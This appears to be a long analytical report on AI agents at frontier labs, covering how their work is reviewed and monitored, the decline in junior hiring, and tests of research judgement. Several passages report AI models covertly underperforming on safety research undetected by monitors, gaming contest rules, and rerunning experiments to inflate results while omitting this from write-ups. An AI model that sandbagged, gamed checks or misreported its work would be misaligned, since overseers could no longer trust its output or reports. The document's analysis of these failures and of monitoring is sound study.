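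Not all of this growth can be attributed to AI, because the study has no comparison group and both projects became far more popular in these years. In the latest period, vLLM merged work from an average of 274 people a month, at about three pull requests each, which doesn't require an agent. The researchers argue that people drove the growth because bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests. But people usually submit agent-written changes from their personal accounts, so this figure doesn't measure how much AI wrote.

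The study also leaves out comments on specific lines of code, where reviewers do much of their detailed work. It is therefore evidence that people and bots discuss each change more, but not that they check it more carefully.

Trust may explain the contrast with the software company. About 40% of the people whose work vLLM and SGLang merge in a given month are first-time contributors, so maintainers have a reason to ask questions. At the company, reviewers knew the authors and everyone worked toward the same target. A frontier lab is more like the company, but its agents resemble first-time contributors in some ways. They may have little information about a project's history, and an agent that did well on one task may not do well on the next.

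### Whether automated review can take over

Having AI do more of the reviewing is the obvious way to reduce the time people spend supervising agents. If an automated reviewer cut the human review in the earlier example from an hour and a half to half an hour, delegating with a 76% success rate would save about five hours per task instead of four.

Anthropic already relies on automation to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL. The company has around 3,500 employees, so people could not have watched every agent. A system screens each action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

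Other monitors check the work afterwards. IT之家 reports that they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and send the 50 or so with the highest priority to a person. People see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. This makes supervision manageable, but its quality depends almost entirely on how well the system ranks the transcripts.

Monitoring for dangerous actions is in some ways easier than judging research. An attempt to delete a database is suspicious no matter who makes it, but an experiment that compares the wrong two models can look normal to a reviewer who doesn't know what the researcher wanted to find out.

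An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose 24% of an agent's work is faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Then 4.8% of the work gets through with a fault. But if half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the rest, 14.4% gets through, three times as much. Using a model from another company might help, though models trained on similar data can share misunderstandings.

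Agents can also do poor work in ways that monitors don't check for. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

Automated review will probably take over most line-by-line reading of ordinary code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it had taken over much of this reading within a year, without a visible rise in reverted changes. The case for automated review is weaker for training code and experimental results, where faults are harder to see and a large run may depend on the code or result being right. For this work, people still have to decide what counts as a correct answer and test the automated reviewers, for example by planting known errors to see how many they catch.

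The number of people needed to supervise agents depends on how fast the number of agents grows. If automated review cut the human attention needed per agent hour from 10 minutes to 1, a lab running six agent hours per employee hour could supervise them with a tenth of the effort. But if the time saved led the lab to run ten times as many agents, it would need as many supervisors as before.

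## Hiring and the case that junior engineers are replaced first

When a lab gets more work from agents, any change in whom it wants to employ shows in its hiring before its headcount, because employers find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to dismiss someone. In interviews with Anthropic's economists for *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If AI is replacing staff at frontier labs, the first people affected are probably those the labs would otherwise have hired, who are usually assumed to be junior engineers.

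### Anthropic's hiring since early 2025

In their October study, Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. By mid-2026, only 6% of the company's technical job postings were for juniors, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. In non-technical departments, juniors made up 26% of hires and 25% of staff, and neither share had changed much.

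A falling share doesn't have to mean a falling number, because Anthropic tripled in size within a year. Token Runner quotes the study as saying that technical hiring kept growing. Hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, so technical staff went from 61% of the company to 56%. For an imaginary company that had 100 employees and now has 300, these percentages give the following numbers:

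| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 300 |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 |

The number of juniors nearly doubles while their share of technical staff falls by a third. The actual increase may differ somewhat, because the percentages don't all cover the same months and some people who joined as juniors in 2025 have since been promoted.

The number of juniors Anthropic hires is harder to work out. With a junior share of 9% instead of 27%, the company has to hire three times as many technical people to bring in the same number of juniors. If technical hiring only doubled, it hired a third fewer juniors than before. But a company that triples in size may well triple its hiring, so the number of juniors hired could have risen or fallen.

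Whether AI replaced juniors depends on how many Anthropic would have hired without it. Suppose technical hires rose from 100 to 300 while junior hires stayed at 27. If the junior share had not changed, Anthropic would have hired 81 juniors, so more experienced people would have filled the other 54 places. Nobody would have lost a job, but 54 juniors who might have started their careers there would have had to look elsewhere.

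In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. These answers are useful because headcount alone can't show how many people the managers would have hired without AI. But a manager who reports hiring less may have postponed one hire or ten.

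The machine-learning managers reported the stronger effect, which is surprising because their teams are closer to research. If AI took over routine programming before research, one would expect a weaker effect on those teams.

The timing is consistent with AI having caused part of the decline, but probably not all of it. Postings for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025, as agents began to run for hours on their own. Core technical teams first discussed needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and by April engineering and research teams had made hiring at lower grades less of a priority. In early 2025, however, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged, so any decline in those months probably had other causes.

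### What interviewers look for

Wilmers and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to read interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. 华尔街见闻 reports that the share of assessments mentioning skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15% for technical jobs, and from about 7% to about 28% for non-technical jobs. Interviewers for technical jobs wrote more about autonomy and judgement, and relatively less about expertise in a particular field. One hiring manager expected models to remain better at some subjects than others, and wanted people who could move between them.

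Hochstein infers that a lack of specialist knowledge isn't why Anthropic is passing over juniors. By the new criteria, a graduate with unusually good judgement could beat a specialist with ten years' experience. But judgement is hard to demonstrate without a record of past decisions, so interviewers may treat years of experience as evidence of it. Hochstein doubts that Anthropic has separate interviews for judgement and autonomy, and suspects that interviewers look for both in ordinary coding and design exercises.

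The classifier counts how often interviewers mention a quality, which may differ from how much that quality affects their decisions. For example, interviewers may mention skill with AI tools more often just because every candidate now has some.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

There is much less evidence from other labs, and little of it separates juniors from everyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company planned to slow its hiring dramatically because AI would let it do much more with fewer people. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI intended to nearly double its staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Both can be true if OpenAI would otherwise have grown even faster, and many of the new jobs were in sales and other work outside research. But the contrast is a good reason to give a lab's actions more weight than its chief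 executive's predictions.

Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025 while it continued to hire for the small group building its most advanced models. In the internal memo announcing the cuts, Meta argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, an organizational reason that would have made sense before coding agents existed.

The available figures on graduate hiring cover whole companies. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a finding by the venture capital firm SignalFire that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, had fallen by about 65% since 2019. Most engineers at these companies don't work on frontier models, so the figure shows little about Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams.

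Much of this decline also came too early for agents to have caused it. SignalFire (2025) reported that the share of new graduates finding work at seven of the largest technology companies had already more than halved since 2022. For most of that period, AI tools could suggest short pieces of code and answer questions, but couldn't take over a junior engineer's tasks. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which hurts new applicants most, with or without AI.

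### The argument for juniors first

The argument that labs will replace junior engineers first has three premises:

1. Juniors mostly do tasks that someone else has specified and whose results are easy to check.
2. Agents are best at tasks of this kind.
3. A lab that can give such tasks to agents will want fewer juniors.

华尔街见闻 explains Anthropic's figures by saying that entry-level work tends to follow clear rules and consists largely of carrying out instructions, which current models do well.

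Juniors do work on tasks that others specify, almost by definition. But their work isn't always easy to check, and senior work isn't always hard to check. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Junior task | Fix a broken export button | Read training data and remove misleading examples |
| Senior task | Make a GPU kernel run twice as fast | Decide what the team should build next quarter |

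Writing fast GPU kernels usually takes years of experience, but an engineer can easily tell whether a new kernel is an improvement by confirming that it gives the same results as the old one and timing both. Removing misleading training data takes less experience, but someone has to reread much of the data to know whether a junior engineer did it well.

In 2025, Anthropic staff were already choosing what to delegate to Claude partly by how much effort it took to check the result. One employee told the company's interviewers that Claude was amazing for everything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Others gave it work that was self-contained, repetitive or unimportant. A lot of junior work fits that description, but so can work that a senior engineer would otherwise do.

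Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends heavily on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a kernel takes an expert eight hours to improve, half an hour to specify for an agent, and six minutes to check with automated tests. Delegation then saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 7.5% of the time. If a training dataset takes a junior engineer four hours to clean, half an hour to specify, and an hour and a half to check, the agent has to succeed more than 50% of the time. A lab would delegate the expert's task first unless agents were much worse at it.

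Agents' results don't follow seniority closely either. In OpenAI's November tests, agents did far better at checking training runs, which labs often assign to experienced engineers, than at complex coding tasks. Agents tend to be better at well-specified, checkable tasks, partly because labs can train models by trial and error on tasks a computer can score. This supports the second premise but doesn't by itself show that junior engineers are replaced first.

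### Performance engineers

When specialist work is easy to check, AI can match applicants even for highly paid jobs, as Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers shows. Since early 2024, applicants have taken this test, which involves speeding up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 have completed it, and dozens of them now work at the company. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes how Tristan Hume, who designed the test, had to change it with each new Claude model. Given the same time limit as the applicants, Claude Opus 4 outperformed most of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the strongest.

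Claude's help for performance engineers also changed whom the company wanted to hire. Hochstein quotes an employee from the October study who said it "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Performance engineers were among the first to notice a change despite their seniority, which suggests that seniority alone does not protect people from automation.

The example is limited because a timed test covers only one part of the job, and people could still beat the models when they had unlimited time. Performance engineers also decide which parts of a training run are worth speeding up, and get new clusters working. The team's search for different people doesn't mean it wanted fewer of them.

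Agents seem to take over tasks sooner when the results are easy to check, but whether a lab still wants the person who did those tasks depends on that person's other work. When agents take over kernel writing, an experienced performance engineer can spend more time choosing what to optimize. A junior who only writes kernels to someone else's specification has fewer other tasks to move to. This is a better reason to expect labs to replace juniors first than the claim that all their work is easy to check. It also implies that a senior engineer who does one narrow, measurable task extremely well may be more likely to be replaced than a junior with varied work.

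### Whether a lab with agents still wants juniors

The third premise fails if agents make juniors much more useful. A senior engineer at Anthropic said in 2025 that the tools were making junior engineers more productive and bolder in the projects they took on. Less experienced developers also gained more in most early trials of code completion. If a junior with agents can do most of what a senior does for half the pay, a lab has a reason to hire more juniors.

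Atlassian, which sells work-management software, makes a related objection on its company blog. It studied AI use among more than 2,200 of its new engineers, surveyed over 560 technology workers, and found that new graduates are more likely to use AI every day. It argues that many companies hiring fewer graduates are also struggling to move beyond AI trial projects. But companies in financial trouble may both freeze hiring and adopt new tools slowly, so one problem needn't cause the other. The objection also applies poorly to frontier labs, where nearly everyone already uses agents.

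Junior engineers are less useful with agents if they can't tell when the agents are wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, a security engineer recalled Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind "a very talented junior engineer might propose". An inexperienced engineer might well have accepted it.

Wages may matter less than the attention of experienced staff, which both juniors and agents use up. For example, a senior might spend four hours a week guiding a junior who finishes two tasks, or the same four hours directing agents that finish six. If the senior has no other time to spare, the lab gets more done with the agents even if the junior works for free.

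The comparison changes if the junior can direct agents too. A junior who supervises agents for 30 hours a week at half the senior's rate would finish about 22 tasks, while the lab would lose the six that the senior could have finished in the four hours spent helping the junior. So a junior's value depends on whether they can check agents' work well enough that no one else has to check it again. Anthropic's growing interest in autonomy and judgement suggests that its managers are looking for people who can do this.

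New graduates could meet that standard much sooner in some jobs than in others. A graduate who knows how a web page should behave can tell whether an agent has fixed a button, but may not notice that an agent has compared two models unfairly if they have never trained a large one. A lab could then keep hiring juniors to work on its products while hiring fewer for research, which would be consistent with the managers' answers in April.

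### Whether a model can do a junior's whole job

A lab would have reason to stop hiring junior engineers if a model could do everything they do. Anthropic has asked small groups of its staff whether its models can, and reports their answers in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models' abilities and risks.

| Model | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None thought it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher |
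| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None thought that three months of work on the surrounding software could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of such work |

The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 is less clear than it looks because some respondents first gave more optimistic answers, then changed them when Anthropic asked what they meant. Follow-up questions can correct misunderstandings, but if a company questions only the people who say yes, the count can only go down. Anthropic didn't follow up for Claude Mythos Preview, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered those numbers too. Part of the rise between February and April may therefore come from the change in method.

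The groups were also small, and their members knew that their answers could affect which safety precautions the company had to take. Many used Claude heavily, so they had seen what it does well but may also have seen more of its failures.

In April 2026, 17 of the 18 people surveyed did not think a model could yet replace an entry-level researcher, but engineering and research teams were already giving less priority to hiring at lower grades. Both can be true because agents can reduce the number of juniors a lab needs before any single model can do a junior's whole job. If agents can do 70% of the work of ten juniors, three juniors can do the rest, and a lab that needs no additional output can leave seven positions unfilled. A lab that started to worry about junior hiring only when a model could replace a junior would therefore have started too late.

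### Other explanations for the decline

A fast-growing company may prefer experienced people because it needs them to be useful at once and has few staff with time to train newcomers. This is a natural explanation for a company that tripled in a year, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's non-technical departments, which grew faster than the technical ones with little change in their share of juniors. The comparison is imperfect because AI also affects office work. One administrative assistant at Anthropic had built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team was already past using Claude to augment entry-level administrative jobs.

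Anthropic may also have had a better choice of senior applicants. Experienced engineers had more reason to apply as it became one of the best-known companies in the world, with shares that might soon be worth a great deal. A manager who can choose between a proven engineer and a promising graduate may pick the engineer without thinking about AI. The published figures don't rule this out. But a better choice of applicants doesn't easily explain why expertise in a particular field came to count for less, since an employer with many specialists to choose from could demand more expertise.

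The number of juniors at Anthropic also grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work, according to 华尔街见闻. This suggests that AI played a part, because growth or a good supply of applicants alone wouldn't necessarily produce that pattern. But it is only a correlation, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to favour experienced people in jobs with complex work.

The researchers who discussed the October study in the Guardian were more sceptical of it. According to Bot Mutiny, one of them, the Yale social scientist Julián Posada, said that the study reflected the view of a company seeking investors and that no outside auditors had checked it. Investors might indeed welcome the news that Anthropic could grow with fewer people, which is a reason to want independent figures. But appealing to investors doesn't explain why the study also reported results that could embarrass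 the company, such as a fall in junior hiring. Critics and politicians could easily hold that against a business that says it wants AI to benefit everyone.

Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that job markets exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Frank also mentioned "AI-washing", in which managers credit AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Both points are important in the wider economy, which Frank was discussing, but they apply less to Anthropic, which had no mass layoffs to excuse and whose junior postings fell most sharply three years after ChatGPT's release.

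Research on the wider economy partly supports the idea that AI affects beginners first. According to Fortune (2025), Stanford researchers led by Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in exposed jobs, but some signs that employers were hiring young people into those jobs more slowly.

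AI probably explains a good part of Anthropic's change since December 2025, when the fall in postings, the managers' accounts and the arrival of much better agents coincided. It is much less certain how much of the earlier decline AI explains. A lab could help settle this by publishing how many juniors apply, are interviewed and are hired for each kind of job. If strong juniors still apply in the same numbers and the lab turns them down for work that agents now do, that would be much better evidence of replacement than a falling percentage.

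### The training problem

Most senior engineers start as juniors, so a lab that stops hiring juniors reduces its own future supply of seniors. Suppose a lab loses 10 of its 100 seniors a year, and a junior takes five years to become a senior. To replace the seniors from within, the lab has to hire at least 10 juniors a year. If it hires only about three, it will eventually have to find about seven seniors a year elsewhere. The shortage will take five years to appear because the juniors it already employs will keep moving up until then.

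A lab can avoid the problem by hiring senior engineers trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, none will train new ones. Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a newly trained engineer can take a better offer from a rival. SignalFire's figures suggest that the large technology companies, which used to train many of these engineers, have also cut back on hiring beginners. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called Anthropic's approach "shortsighted" in the Guardian.

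Even juniors who find jobs may learn less than earlier juniors did. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, a senior employee said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because they asked Claude first. Others worried about losing the skills they needed to judge Claude's code. One found it harder to take the time to learn something when producing results was so easy.

The best evidence on learning comes from a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Anthropic published in January. The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. They all had to write programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that was able to write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

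Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which matters for labs because engineers who supervise agents spend much of their time looking for mistakes in code they didn't write.

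Not everyone who used the assistant learned less. People who asked it to explain ideas, or who had it write code and then made sure they understood the result, did much better on the quiz than those who handed it the whole task. This difference is weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. But it suggests a lab could protect juniors' learning by changing how they use AI, without forbidding it.

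The trial was also too short to show how much a junior learns in two years at a lab, since it tested people on a new library immediately after one session. An engineer who uses agents may understand each piece of code less well but see many more projects, experiments and failures over those two years. Staff in Anthropic's interviews said that Claude helped them learn faster and work in areas they would once have avoided. These self-reports may be wrong, since developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Still, faster feedback could well help people learn which ideas work, even if they become worse at writing code by hand.

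A different reply is that some of what juniors no longer learn won't matter. Few engineers today can write the instructions a processor runs, because compilers reliably do it for them. But lab staff still have to check what agents produce, which engineers almost never have to do with a compiler's output. They will need to be able to read and debug code until agents need much less supervision.

AI might also learn to do senior work before the shortage arrives. If models can match the best human researchers within a couple of years, as Patel expects, a lab gains little from training people who will be ready in five years. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is closer, a lab that hires few juniors now could spend most of the 2030s short of experienced people. Training juniors unnecessarily wastes some salaries and some of the senior engineers' time, but a lab that wrongly stops training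 them can't produce experienced engineers quickly, however much it spends. Because the forecasts are so far apart, hiring some juniors is a reasonable precaution, and their salaries are small compared with the billions these companies spend on computing power.

Anthropic has done more for its current staff than for people at the start of their careers. It tracks jobs at risk of disruption and reassigns people whose work AI has taken over. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that Claude's users see. The team began generating these texts with AI in the spring, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

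These measures help people who already have a job. The October study acknowledges that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires", and also calls for government policy on retraining and income support. Retraining alone wouldn't solve the problem if employers increasingly want judgement that people mostly acquire at work. A lab could instead hire a fixed number of beginners each year, have them predict the results of experiments before agents run them, and give senior staff time to discuss the beginners' mistakes with them. That would use some of the attention labs are short of, so a lab under pressure to release its next model would be tempted to postpone it.

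## Research judgement and the case that it is replaced last

Labs that hire for judgement are betting that agents will lack it for some time. In research, judgement means choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Running someone else's experiment takes different skills. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train two small models on the same data, one with sparse attention and one without, and to score both on the same tests. The agent has to write correct code and run it. The researcher has already decided that sparse attention is a better use of processor time than other ideas, and that these tests would reveal any problem. When the scores come back, someone has to decide whether a drop in accuracy comes from sparse attention or from a bug, and whether it would grow in a larger model.

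The line between research judgement and execution isn't sharp. An agent told only to make a program faster chooses dozens of small experiments on its own, and some choices are better than others. But it doesn't have to decide whether a faster program is worth having.

### Why judgement might go last

Training a model by trial and error requires a way to score each attempt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

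A program that times code can score an attempt in ten minutes, or about 50,000 attempts a year on one machine, but a lab that adopts a new kind of attention may need months to find out whether it improved the lab's next big model. Luck makes such slow feedback even less useful. If 30% of one researcher's bets succeed and 20% of another's do, an observer would need to see about 290 bets from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few people make that many large bets in a career.

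Success is also hard to score because experts disagree about what good research is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained to satisfy such reviewers would partly learn noise.

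Finally, much of what researchers know is unwritten. Papers mostly describe what worked, while a researcher also remembers ideas that failed and has a sense of why. Models can't learn this from published text. The obstacle is smaller for a lab's own models, because the lab could train them on its experiment logs and internal discussions.

### Tests of execution

In Anthropic's speed test, a model rewrites a small training program to run faster. The test isolates execution well because the goal and the correctness checks are fixed. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, slightly less than a skilled researcher's 4 times, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The comparison between the two models is fair and shows a seventeenfold improvement in less than a year, although this doesn't mean Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

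The agents that worked for 800 hours on an AI safety problem in April had a harder task, though it was still scored. They investigated whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means that the strong model does only as well as its supervisor, and 100% means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% in about a week, and the agents scored 97%. If the supervisor gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the strong model could get 80 after training on correct answers, those scores correspond to about 65 and 79 questions right.

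The agents had far more working time than two people have in a week, but they used only about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. More importantly, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method can score very well under the rules people wrote for one problem and still fail where the lab would want to use it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 would search the literature, propose a training method, train a model with it for about half an hour, and try again. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

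The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. These methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents hadn't merely found quirks in the scoring. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that agents may not need experienced people to guide them. That seems right for problems like these, where a test takes half an hour and an agent can find out for itself whether an idea is any good.

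An example from OpenAI is closer to a lab's ordinary work. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that Sol handled Luna's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI advertised this as saving its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

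Even with a clear score, somebody has to use judgement to notice when an agent satisfies the rules but defeats their purpose. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing solution and also exploited gaps in the rules.

### Tests of judgement within a fixed problem

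Anthropic tested models on smaller judgements using records of sessions in which its researchers investigated questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

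Choosing moments when the human erred favours the model, which can win most of them even if its judgement is worse. Suppose that in 100 moments a researcher makes the right move 80 times, a model would make it 70 times, and their errors are unrelated. The model is then right in 14 of the 20 moments when the researcher errs, or 70%. Over all 100 moments, however, the researcher is right and the model wrong 24 times, while the reverse happens only 14 times.

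Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would beat researchers' moves overall only if fewer than a third of those moves were strong. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the selection was the same for both models. Still, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and a Claude judge may prefer the kind of suggestion Claude makes.

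*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can already match experts at part of research judgement. The model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but a fixed coding agent carries them out, so the model gains no advantage from being better at programming. The test has eight open-ended problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on a high-end processor. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

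The result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match 40 hours of the expert's experiments with about 17, at roughly a thirtieth of the expert's cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores show no such acceleration. The result seriously challenges the view that all research judgement is safe for years. But each problem came with a score, so no model had to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

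Models are also getting better at detecting unreliable results. Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a test in which an agent has to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that may be wrong. For example, the simulator might leave out a glued joint in the real sample. The agent can design four more experiments before it answers. When the simulator omits some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are reliable at their default settings.

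### Judging proposals

It is harder to test whether a model can tell which research is worth doing, because nobody knows the right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) uses researchers' opinions instead. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals that a Claude model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher clearly and confidently preferred one to the other. Other researchers share these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of them, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

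With so few pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring that well would have been more than one in three. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that its score wasn't only luck.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

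The human judgements used as the standard are unreliable too. Before Baig and colleagues added discussion and selected confident answers, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right, so the benchmark measures whether a model shares researchers' quick opinions, which is only loosely related to whether it can pick good research.

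*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a more practical test by METR. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is the METR staff's own job. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. This standard is stricter than agreement with a colleague's preference, because an evaluation has to be worth running.

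### Whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Each agent had 3,000 processor-hours, so neither failed for lack of a chance to experiment. According to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026), a generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower.

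Both agents also reran almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better. If a method scores 60 on average and its scores typically vary by a point, the best of ten runs will score about 61.5. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A lab that received such reports would need someone able to recognise that they were misleading.

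The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still didn't fully match its results. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. It is hard to say whether execution or judgement failed. If the code had a bug, trusting the experiments was also a mistake.

Kirgis and colleagues published a similar test in August 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

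The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers rejected its drafts, it added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

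Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and already had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have contributed to Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's test.

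Models do worse the more of the problem they have to define for themselves. They beat people when someone gives them a goal and a way to score results, and they can match experts at choosing experiments to reach that goal. They do badly when they have to decide what would count as an interesting answer.

### Whether progress needs much judgement

Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Progress in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible fits this description. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that 77 successive records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. That is a 32-fold speedup, but the average record was less than 5% faster than the one before.

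People still found most of those improvements, and the contest has a fixed goal. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that agents can contribute a great deal without good judgement, as long as people supply it.

This objection matters more for the number of jobs than for the order in which AI takes over tasks. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 5% of their time choosing directions, and agents take over the rest of their work. Five people working full time could then choose directions for the same projects. If the lab had enough experiment compute for four times as many projects, it would need 20. Most of the researchers could therefore lose their jobs at the lab even if judgement is the last thing AI replaces.

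### Whether many experiments can replace good choices

When experiments take few resources, a lab can make up for poor choices about which to run by running many of them. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code in two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they reduced training time by around 11%. A success rate of 3% would be too low for a human researcher, but it was acceptable for the agent because each failed experiment used almost no resources.

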